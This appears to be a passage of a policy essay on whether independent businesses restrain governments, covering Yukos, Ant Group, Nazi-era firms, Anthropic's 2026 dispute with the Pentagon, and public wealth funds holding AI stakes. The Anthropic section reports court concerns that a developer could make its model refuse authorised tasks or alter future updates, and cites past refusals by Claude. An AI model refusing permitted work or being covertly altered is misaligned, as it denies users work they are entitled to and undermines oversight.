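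Business owners who could resist a government may see no reason to. In *Contingent Democrats* (2000), Bellin compares industrialists in countries that industrialised late. She argues that their support for democracy depends mainly on how much their profits rely on officials' discretion and how much they fear that poor voters would threaten their property.

| Country | Dependence on the state | Fear of poor voters | View of democracy |
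|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | High | High | Opposed |
| Saudi Arabia | High | Low | Ambivalent |
| Mexico, from the late 1970s | Low | High | Leaning in favour |
| South Korea and Brazil, by the late 1980s | Low | Low | In favour |

Saudi Arabia and Mexico matter most here because each had only one of the two obstacles. Saudi businesspeople signed petitions for stronger courts but still declared their loyalty to the monarchy, which subsidised their companies. Mexican exporters, who needed less help from the state, financed an opposition party despite widespread poverty. Bellin takes this to suggest that dependence is the greater obstacle, although one country of each type is weak evidence.

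In the 1960s and 1970s the South Korean government controlled the banks, and companies that wanted credit kept out of opposition politics. During the 1980s the government cut cheap loans and trade protection, while the largest companies found other sources of finance. In 1991 Chung Ju Yung, the founder of Hyundai, set up a party to challenge the government, and it won 17% of the vote the following year. But mass protests had already forced competitive elections in 1987, and Bellin notes that business did not lead those protests.

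Bellin acknowledges that she chose countries because their outcomes differed, and that ten cases cannot settle an argument about four variables (she also studies two for trade unions). Her explanation still supports the part of Hayek's argument about dependence, but it gives much less support to the idea that independent owners will use their freedom to defend other people's freedom.

Germany in 1933 is the hardest case for the idea that independent business restrains governments. In *Betting on Hitler* (2008), Ferguson and Voth collected the share prices of 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange. They counted a company as connected to the Nazi party if the company itself, or someone on its management or supervisory board, had given the party money or important political support. About one in seven companies, 115 in all, were connected. These included many of the largest and made up more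 than half of the market by value.

Hitler became chancellor on January 30. Between mid-January and mid-March, the connected companies' shares outperformed the others' by 5% to 8%. There had been no significant gap in the previous two months. The gap widened most between February and March, when new elections gave the Nazis and their allies a majority.

On February 20, between these two dates, Hitler told a group of industrialists and bankers that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Hermann Göring added that the coming election would surely be the last for ten years. The meeting set up a campaign fund of 3 million Reichsmarks. The 81 connected companies whose value is known were worth an average of 42.3 million Reichsmarks, or about 3.4 billion in total. An extra gain of 5% to 8% on that total is 170 million to 270 million, at least 57 times the fund. The comparison is rough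 because not all of these companies contributed, but it suggests that the contributions were small compared with the gains investors expected.

Share prices cannot show that business put Hitler in power. The historian Henry Turner found that large companies rarely gave much to the Nazis before 1933. In Hamburg, executives linked to the main shipping companies refused when Nazi supporters asked them to back a petition to make Hitler chancellor. Their refusal did not prevent his appointment, and no large group of companies tried to stop it.

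### Yukos and Ant Group

In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man and controlled the oil company Yukos. He funded opposition parties, and at a televised meeting in February he raised official corruption with President Vladimir Putin. Security officers arrested him in October. The tax authorities demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos, and in December 2004 the government auctioned its main production unit. An unknown company bought the unit for about $9.4 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that company within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

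Yukos sold oil to many foreign buyers, but most of its exports went through state-owned pipelines, and it could not move its oil fields. An arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded its former majority shareholders about $50 billion in 2014, too late to save the company. Yukos had avoided tax aggressively, so the case against it had some basis. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2011 that Russia had violated the company's rights, but found that a political motive had not been proved.

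Ant Group, a Chinese payments and lending company, had about a billion users in 2020. That October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later, two days before trading was due to begin, the authorities halted Ant's stock-market listing, which would have raised about $34 billion and been the largest in history. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, and a share buyback that year valued the company at about $79 billion, down from more than $300 billion before the listing was halted.

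Regulators had reason to worry about Ant, because it arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while banks carried nearly all the risk. But they had known this when they approved its listing less than two weeks earlier, so Jack Ma's speech probably affected their decision to suspend it. Ant's billion users gave it little protection because it needed official licences to serve any of them.

### What lets a business act as a check

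When a company earns income from many customers, no single customer can ruin it. Yukos and Ant both had this advantage, but officials controlled the pipelines and licences that connected them to their customers. Peru's media companies were vulnerable through their advertisers. The state became the country's biggest advertiser, increasing its spending by 52% between 1997 and 1999, and Montesinos asked companies he dealt with to advertise in friendly outlets. A company is safer if it can reach customers without officials' permission and those customers do not depend on officials.

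To protect property, judges must be willing to examine the purpose of an official act as well as its legal form. Ivcher lost his channel through a rule on foreign ownership, and Yukos lost its oil fields through tax claims. By 1997, 73% of Peru's judges held provisional posts from which the government could dismiss them, so Ivcher had little hope of an impartial hearing. Courts also have to act before the company collapses, whereas the award to Yukos's shareholders came afterward.

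If there are several rival owners, one is more likely to refuse a government's demands, and a rival may profit from publishing what the others suppress. Companies that rely on the same lender or supplier should count as one owner. The few owners of AI compute are in some ways like Peru's television channels, because any of them could cause trouble by refusing, but officials can approach them one by one.

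A business owner's ability to leave restrains a government only if the government would lose something it values. Ivcher went into exile, but his channel stayed in Peru and broadcast propaganda for Fujimori. Khodorkovsky could have left Russia, but Yukos's oil fields would have stayed. Even when a whole company can leave, threatening to leave may protect critics better than leaving, because a company that has left no longer employs or publishes anyone in the country.

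Finally, owners need a shared reason to resist. Suppose ten companies worth $1 billion each face a 10% chance of seizure, an expected loss of $100 million per company. If all ten resist together, they will succeed at a cost of $50 million each. A company that resists alone will fail and lose $300 million. Each should therefore join if it expects the others to, and stay quiet otherwise. Officials can break up the alliance by convincing nine companies that they are safe, because those nine then have nothing to gain by paying $50 million to save the tenth.

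Something similar may have happened in Russia. In 2000 Putin reportedly let leading businessmen know they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, most of them protested cautiously or not at all. Many had acquired their companies cheaply, in privatisations the public thought corrupt, so they had reason to fear being next.

These conditions come from a few cases, and none of them guarantees that businesses will restrain a government. *El Comercio* broadcast the tape even though its country lacked reliable courts. German companies in early 1933 still had many customers and rivals, yet some of the largest helped pay for Hitler's campaign.

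### Could the same businesses capture the state?

Yukos, which could fund opponents of the president, also shows why people distrust businesses strong enough to resist a government. Khodorkovsky gained control of the company in 1995 through a scheme in which bankers lent the government money and ended up with valuable state companies at low prices. The following year, leading bankers helped to pay for President Boris Yeltsin's re-election. By 2003 one of Yukos's main shareholders, Vladimir Dubov, chaired the parliamentary subcommittee on taxation, so the company could help to write the tax rules for its own industry.

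Hayek answered this objection by arguing that a world in which the wealthy are powerful is better than one in which only the powerful can become wealthy. He also thought that even a millionaire employer had less power over him than the lowest official who wields the state's coercive power. These are good replies to someone who wants the state to own everything, but they are much weaker against someone who wants to keep private business while breaking up the largest companies and limiting their political spending.

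Resisting a government and capturing it require different powers. Channel N needed only to broadcast a tape without permission, whereas Dubov's position gave Yukos a say in how the state taxed everyone in the oil industry. Laws can protect the power to refuse through fair trials and secure contracts, and restrict the purchase of influence through disclosure rules and spending limits. Rival owners help with both, because some may refuse an official's demand and others may oppose a rule that favours a competitor. But in the survey of post-communist firms, those buying laws were often newcomers, so breaking up large companies would not end capture.

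Campaign money is the hardest case, because donations like those that helped Kenya's opposition unite could also have been used to buy a law. A ban on business donations would protect a president who can fund a campaign from the treasury. A low limit on each company's donations would do less harm where hundreds of companies can afford to give, since a challenger could still raise enough without owing much to any of them. If only three or four companies have money to spare, the same limit could leave the challenger with almost nothing, but without it she could become dependent on whichever company pays.

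## When an AI company refuses a government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the lawsuits made public many of the emails and memos that usually stay private in such disputes.

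### Two limits and a deadline

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat those limits as a security problem, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

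That autumn the Pentagon asked for new terms covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the other that it is essential to it.

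Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

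### What the designation does

The formal designation is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. For example, an engine maker that uses Claude to design parts for army trucks and city buses would have to stop using it only for the trucks. Under the announcement, the company would have had to drop Claude altogether or give up its military work. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the wider ban.

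Even the narrow version is awkward for Anthropic's customers. Mayer Brown (2026) warned defence contractors that government customers and larger contractors might tell them not to use Anthropic's products on covered work. A contractor may also find that software it bought contains Claude. Trade associations told the California court that their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

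The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Suspended the government's actions on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
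| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, September 25 |

Both laws had seen little use. The legal publication Lawfare knew of only one publicly reported case before Anthropic's.

### Why the courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids. Much of the evidence came from Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. To win, the government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin thought the government's behaviour suggested otherwise, since officials had kept negotiating and later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

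Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, and that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing. She also found procedural faults, including that the Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. But she did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

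The Washington judges applied a different definition of risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. He held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's "noble intentions" did not help it, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic could not alter an installed model, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply altered updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed those problems.

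Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Almost every software company decides what its product will and won't do. If that counts as manipulation, officials could designate nearly any of them as supply chain risks.

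The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Both courts considered whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse expects it to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).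 For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but Anthropic may still sell to other agencies.

### What refusing cost

The $200 million agreement was worth slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether Anthropic lost all of it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts, but the government told the California court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

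Losing other customers could have cost far more. Over 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and "multiple billions of dollars" of total revenue in 2026. It now says its exclusion cost it billions in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has tested that figure.

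Anthropic's growth elsewhere far exceeded whatever it lost. Its annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion at the end of March to $68 billion in the third quarter. Lin gave this growth little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures she was reviewing. But the narrower designation, under the other law, stayed in force throughout and evidently did not stop Anthropic from growing, though nobody can say how much the company would have grown without it.

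Investors also kept backing Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, the largest in history. On November 20, the day after trading began, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. The shares traded that morning about 10% below their first closing price, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had already fallen 16% from their peak the day before, so his remark cannot have caused the whole decline.

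### What the rivals did

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It is less clear whether OpenAI accepted exactly what Anthropic had refused. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, and he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. But the OpenAI deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei, an angry competitor, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

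Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Four technology trade associations filed another, as did a group of investors. Supporting Anthropic through an association is safer for a company than doing so in its own name, and it costs much less than turning down a contract.

The classical argument for private wealth overlooks how competition among suppliers can also help a government. A government looking for one willing AI developer benefits from having several to ask, just as a newspaper looking for one brave printer benefits from having many. If five developers could do the work and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Anthropic could, at least formally, keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop other developers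 from supplying AI for them.

### How independent was Anthropic?

Anthropic sold mostly to private customers and could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, whereas Intel was short of money when it agreed to give the government a stake. The government also had something to lose, since the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, and other agencies wanted Mythos.

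Anthropic was most vulnerable through its compute, because it rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the US military. Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have made them choose between the military and Anthropic. Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it might not have survived losing both cloud companies at once. The announcement had no legal basis, but the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by giving its next contracts to companies that complied.

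Anthropic's independence depended heavily on the courts. Lin suspended the ban 17 days after Anthropic sued, quickly enough to reassure customers and suppliers. The Washington case took 200 days, and the government won. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the government only had to win once, which makes overlapping powers valuable to officials who want to pressure a company.

Anthropic's ability to leave was also limited. It could walk away from a contract, unless the government used the Defense Production Act, but it could hardly move its business abroad, because much of the compute it rents is in American data centres. Operating in the United States also left it subject to orders from other officials, such as the Commerce Department's export order in June, which led Anthropic to switch off two models.

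Anthropic therefore meets the basic test of an independent business actor, since it refused the government and survived. But its revenue was growing unusually fast and it won an early ruling in court, and a smaller developer might have had neither advantage.

### The case for the Pentagon

Voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws that bind the armed forces, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can add its own limits to what the law allows, it has a say in military policy that citizens never gave it and cannot take away. People who worry about companies capturing the state should find that uncomfortable, even if they like these particular limits.

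Another practical worry is that a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to approve an exception. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. A model is also harder to inspect than a truck, because its maker trains every new version and tests may miss a hidden change. Lawfare thought the designation had serious legal problems but agreed that Claude raised some concerning questions about reliability.

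These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons for the designation. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch suppliers, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easier. A company that declines to sell a product for one purpose has not vetoed that purpose, so long as the government can get the product elsewhere. The risk of tampering would also have remained if Anthropic had signed. The government itself told the California court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. A supplier that states its limits openly is arguably easier to plan around than one that agrees to everything.

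The appeal to elected officials also depends on them having set the limits. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, and that the department could withdraw it at any time. For those weapons, "all lawful uses" comes close to meaning whatever the Pentagon permits itself. The best answer would be an act of Congress, which would have the democratic authority Anthropic lacks and bind every supplier.

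### After the contract is signed

Forethought argues that companies are badly placed to police how governments use AI, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Anthropic, for example, could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see directly how the military used Claude. Its ban on mass surveillance was a contractual promise that it had no technical means to enforce. If officials had broken that promise, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

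For a company in that position, refusing to sign may be the only dependable check it has. It could try to train a model to refuse forbidden tasks whoever is using it, but the Washington majority counted such built-in restrictions as evidence of a supply-chain risk. It could also ask later how its model was used, but this too can count against it. After an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, Michael cited the question as one reason to distrust the company, even though Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

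Forethought would rather leave oversight to people with the authority to inspect how the government uses AI. It proposes that agencies log their use of AI and that software automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. Someone outside the Pentagon could then check whether it was keeping to its terms, including with suppliers that had asked for no limits.

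## Separating the government's roles as owner, regulator and customer

The US Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also decides which advanced chips companies may export. If it refuses a licence to one of Intel's rivals, those shares may rise in value. An honest official would ignore that, but the rival cannot check whether the official did.

Congress may soon give the Commerce Department another job, regulating frontier AI. By early December 2026, lawmakers had put forward three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would place a new regulator inside the department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the department also owned part of OpenAI, it would be deciding when OpenAI's competitors could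 release their models.

### Who does what now

Other parts of the government also combine roles. The shareholding figures below come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). They add up to 32, but the council counts only 30 deals, probably because two agencies share some of them.

| Agency | Owns | Regulates | Buys | Subsidises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
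| Commerce | 17 deals, including Intel | Exports of chips and AI models | Little AI | Chip factories |
| Defense | 7 deals | Can exclude suppliers from military work | Chips and AI models | Suppliers, through loans |
| Development Finance Corporation | 6 deals | Nothing | Nothing | Projects abroad |
| Energy | 2 deals | Little AI | Supercomputers | Energy and research projects |
| Federal Trade Commission | Nothing | Competition and consumer protection | Little AI | Nothing |

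Congress could separate the roles at Commerce by putting the AI regulator elsewhere or by moving the department's shares to another body. A new regulatory agency would have to recruit people who understand chips and can test models, whereas Commerce already employs some. Moving the shares would be easier, because a passive owner needs very few staff. A fund that issued no licences and awarded no grants could hold the Intel stake just as well.

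This would remove the department's own financial interest, but the president could still give orders to both the fund and the department. The government as a whole would still profit from decisions that helped Intel. Its profit would depend on the size of its stakes, and proposals for public ownership of AI companies range from a few percent to half.

### Four plans for a public wealth fund

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in a wide range of businesses, including AI companies, according to Corsummit. The Decoder reports that the proceeds would go directly to citizens. Sam Altman later suggested instead that OpenAI and other leading developers each give the government 5% of their shares.

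In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would transfer half of every large AI company to a public fund. The following month, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposed a fund that would hold only small stakes, with little or no voting power.

| | OpenAI | Altman | Sanders | Kalash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
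| Source of shares | Varied investments, with some money from AI companies | Gifts of 5% from developers | Compulsory issue of new shares | Stakes in companies that receive public support |
| Votes | Not reported | Not reported | Full votes and board seats | Capped or suspended |
| Managers | A national body | Not reported | Seven commissioners | A fund separate from ministries that regulate, buy or use AI |
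| Use of returns | Payments to citizens | A public share of AI's gains | Payments and public services | Public compute, training, energy or payments |
| Power to sell | Not reported | Not reported | No duty to sell | Not specified |

OpenAI's plans leave many details open, and it calls the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory". The most important missing detail is who would vote the shares, because a 5% stake that an official could vote would be very different from a passive one.

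A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and $62.5 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion. The higher figure is about $184 for each American. A fund that paid out 5% of that value every year would give each person about $9 a year. Stakes in several companies would bring in more, but this gift alone would hardly change anyone's income.

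A donated stake in an AI company could make officials reluctant to regulate it, especially if the stake is large. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $6.25 billion on a 5% stake and $62.5 billion on a 50% stake. Kalash warns that AI companies may see a small public stake as political insurance that costs them less than antitrust action or strict regulation.

### Half of every large AI company

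Sanders's bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the enlarged total, so a company with 100 shares would issue another 100. The Treasury would get half of each class of share, including those with extra votes. If SpaceX split off its AI business with the same share structure, Elon Musk's share of the votes in that business would fall from 85% to 42.5%.

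With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority, but it couldn't pass one without the support of at least one other shareholder. Sanders wants the fund to have this blocking power, and his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the fund would block decisions that hurt the American people.

The bill tries to limit politicians' influence over the commission. The president would choose the seven commissioners from lists that Senate and House leaders drew up, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in the companies or take a job with one for five years after leaving. They would have to publish every vote they cast as shareholders.

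But the commissioners' goals are broad: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The directors they chose could pursue these goals against a company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. A commission that disliked an AI assistant's political answers could call them a threat to public safety. The bill also doesn't stagger the commissioners' five-year terms, so if the first seven started together, one president could replace them all at once.

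Paying out the money could be difficult too. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, so an annual payment of 5% would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Companies with operating losses, like OpenAI and Anthropic, rarely pay dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to about 30% after ten years, and it would lose its power to block decisions on its own.

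According to Roll Call (2026), the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, but Trump could still veto it. If it became law, shareholders would almost certainly sue, arguing that the government was taking their property without paying for it.

### A fund without control

Kalash would give the state a share of the gains but keep it out of management. The fund would either have no board seats or fill its seats with independent people whose only job was to look after the fund's money. Companies in which the fund held shares would still be subject to antitrust law, safety rules and liability for harm. Government contracts would still go to open tender, with records that auditors could check.

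These rules would reduce the conflict of interest when Merrowby bids to supply a transcription service to public hospitals. The health ministry would no longer own Merrowby's shares, so the official comparing the bids would not have to explain a fall in her own department's investments if she chose another company. A losing rival could also ask for the tender records.

The weak point of Kalash's proposed fund is how it would get its shares. It would take stakes in companies that benefit from public compute, defence contracts or energy support, and a minister would still choose many of those companies. The minister could also ask a friendly company for a 1% stake and one that criticises the government for 5%. A published formula linking the size of each stake to the value of the government's help would leave less room for favours.

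### How Norway and Alaska protect their funds

Ring-fencing uses legal rules to keep a fund apart from officials who might misuse it. For Norway's sovereign wealth fund, parliament sets the legal framework, the finance ministry writes the investment rules, and the central bank manages the money. The fund invests only abroad and may own no more than 10% of a listed company's voting shares, so ministers cannot use it to rescue a Norwegian company or take over a foreign one.

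The government can spend the fund's money only through the national budget, which parliament must approve. Under a guideline, it should withdraw no more than the fund's expected long-run return, about 3% a year. This is a political agreement, not a law, and the government exceeded the limit during the pandemic. The guideline has lasted since 2001 mainly because most parties support it.

The fund's ethical rules still exposed it to political pressure. In August 2025 the fund excluded the American manufacturer Caterpillar over the Israeli army's use of its bulldozers, and the US State Department objected. That November, parliament paused new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

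The US government could not copy Norway's most useful protection, which is that its fund invests only abroad. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so such a fund would own hardly any of them. A smaller country could use this protection to share in AI profits without owning the companies it regulates most closely, though it might still buy services from them.

In 1976 Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings, but they cannot spend its principal unless voters change the constitution again.

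Politicians have therefore come to fight over the size of the yearly dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. Sanders's bill lists recent payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 payment, made in an election year, included one-off help with energy costs. Sanders cites the dividend as a model, but a citizen's payment can vary this much when politicians set it each year.

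The governor also appoints the fund's six trustees, two of them from the cabinet. The constitution protects the fund's principal but does not protect its chief executive from dismissal. In 2021 the trustees dismissed the chief executive, Angela Rodell, who called it political retribution, which they denied.

In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Tad DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute argues that neither Norway's fund nor Alaska's is a precedent for Sanders's plan, because Norway and Alaska saved money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas Sanders would take shares from private owners. That is a strong objection to the levy, but the same protections could still work for a fund that acquired its shares in another way.

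### Limits on deals made one at a time

The US federal government has no public wealth fund of this kind. Trump ordered a plan for one in February 2025, but a president cannot create one by executive order, as DeHaven notes in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The administration has instead bought stakes in individual companies under several laws.

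Congress could control such deals by requiring its approval, making the terms public, setting a date for selling the shares and banning purchases that enrich officials' families. The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would do some of this. Section 1051 would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. That list does not cover the Commerce Department's stake in Intel or a future stake in an AI developer.

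DeHaven (2026), in *Senate NDAA Would Give the Pentagon an Equity Portfolio*, sets out the main limits:

- The office could invest no more than $500 million in one company and provide no more than 40% of the equity investment in it at the time.
- The Pentagon could not own more than half of a company, and the office could not take board seats.
- The office would have to certify that each investment was necessary, cost-effective and in the interest of national security.
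- It would have to brief the congressional defence committees after signing a term sheet, then wait 15 business days before completing a deal below $50 million and 30 for a larger one.

The bill's definition of an investment includes warrants and revenue-sharing agreements, according to Reason's *Trump Has Used Taxpayer Money To Purchase Stakes in Dozens of Companies* (2026). This makes it harder for officials to avoid the limits by calling a stake something else. But the waiting period only gives the committees time to object. To stop a deal, Congress would normally have to pass another law, which the president could veto.

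The 2037 deadline also applies to buying shares, not selling them. A separate House bill on the Defense Production Act would require the government to sell its stakes when "commercially feasible" and keep its total ownership of a company below 15%. Officials who wanted to keep the shares could probably argue for years that a sale was not yet feasible. A fixed date for selling would be harder to avoid, but buyers might offer less if they knew the government had to sell.

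The ethics rules are disputed. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Washington Technology, 2026) quotes a staff member of the Senate committee who described a "very robust reporting regime and ethics regime" and said the bill would bring the Pentagon's stakes together in one office. But DeHaven found nothing that appeared to stop the president's relatives or political allies from profiting. The venture firm of the president's son Donald Trump Jr. had invested in Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker, before the Pentagon proposed lending it $620 million.

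The committee reportedly rejected an amendment that would have barred stakes in companies tied to the president, his family or his cabinet. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said Republican colleagues had repeatedly worried about offending Trump.

Section 1053 would give the Pentagon 30 days to send the defence committees the full terms of its earlier investments and loans. The Cato Institute wants Congress to keep this section and drop Section 1051. If the bill became law in mid-December, the documents would be due in mid-January, soon after Democrats took control of the committees. The Pentagon would not have to publish the terms, so rival suppliers and journalists might still not see them.

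Neither section was law on December 4, 2026, and it was unclear whether either would survive. Senate Democrats had blocked the defence bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its own version that month, 216 to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, majority leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a large package that might include the defence bill. He said negotiations were continuing and the text might appear that weekend (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026).

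### Should the government own any shares?

DeHaven would reject even a well-written version of section 1051. He argues that limits and reports make government shareholding look responsible and so help make it permanent. He thinks contracts and grants could secure the same supplies without giving officials a reason to care about a company's share price.

The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, takes a similar view. In its paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that part-ownership would lead officials to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers taxes that apply broadly and regulations that cover everyone.

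Supporters of public ownership reply that taxes may not share enough of the gains with the public. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines replace workers, most new wealth will go to whoever owns the machines, so the public needs to own some of them. Steven Boykey Sidley writes in the Daily Maverick that public money paid for much of the research behind AI, and that citizens may ask why they own none of the result.

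A tax on profits can miss increases in a company's value. OpenAI's valuation rose by about $400 billion between March and November 2026 while it was making large losses. A tax on its profits would have raised nothing, whereas a 5% stake would have gained nearly $20 billion on paper, before allowing for any new shares OpenAI issued. A capital gains tax could collect part of that increase when investors sold, but charities and many foreign investors would not have to pay it.

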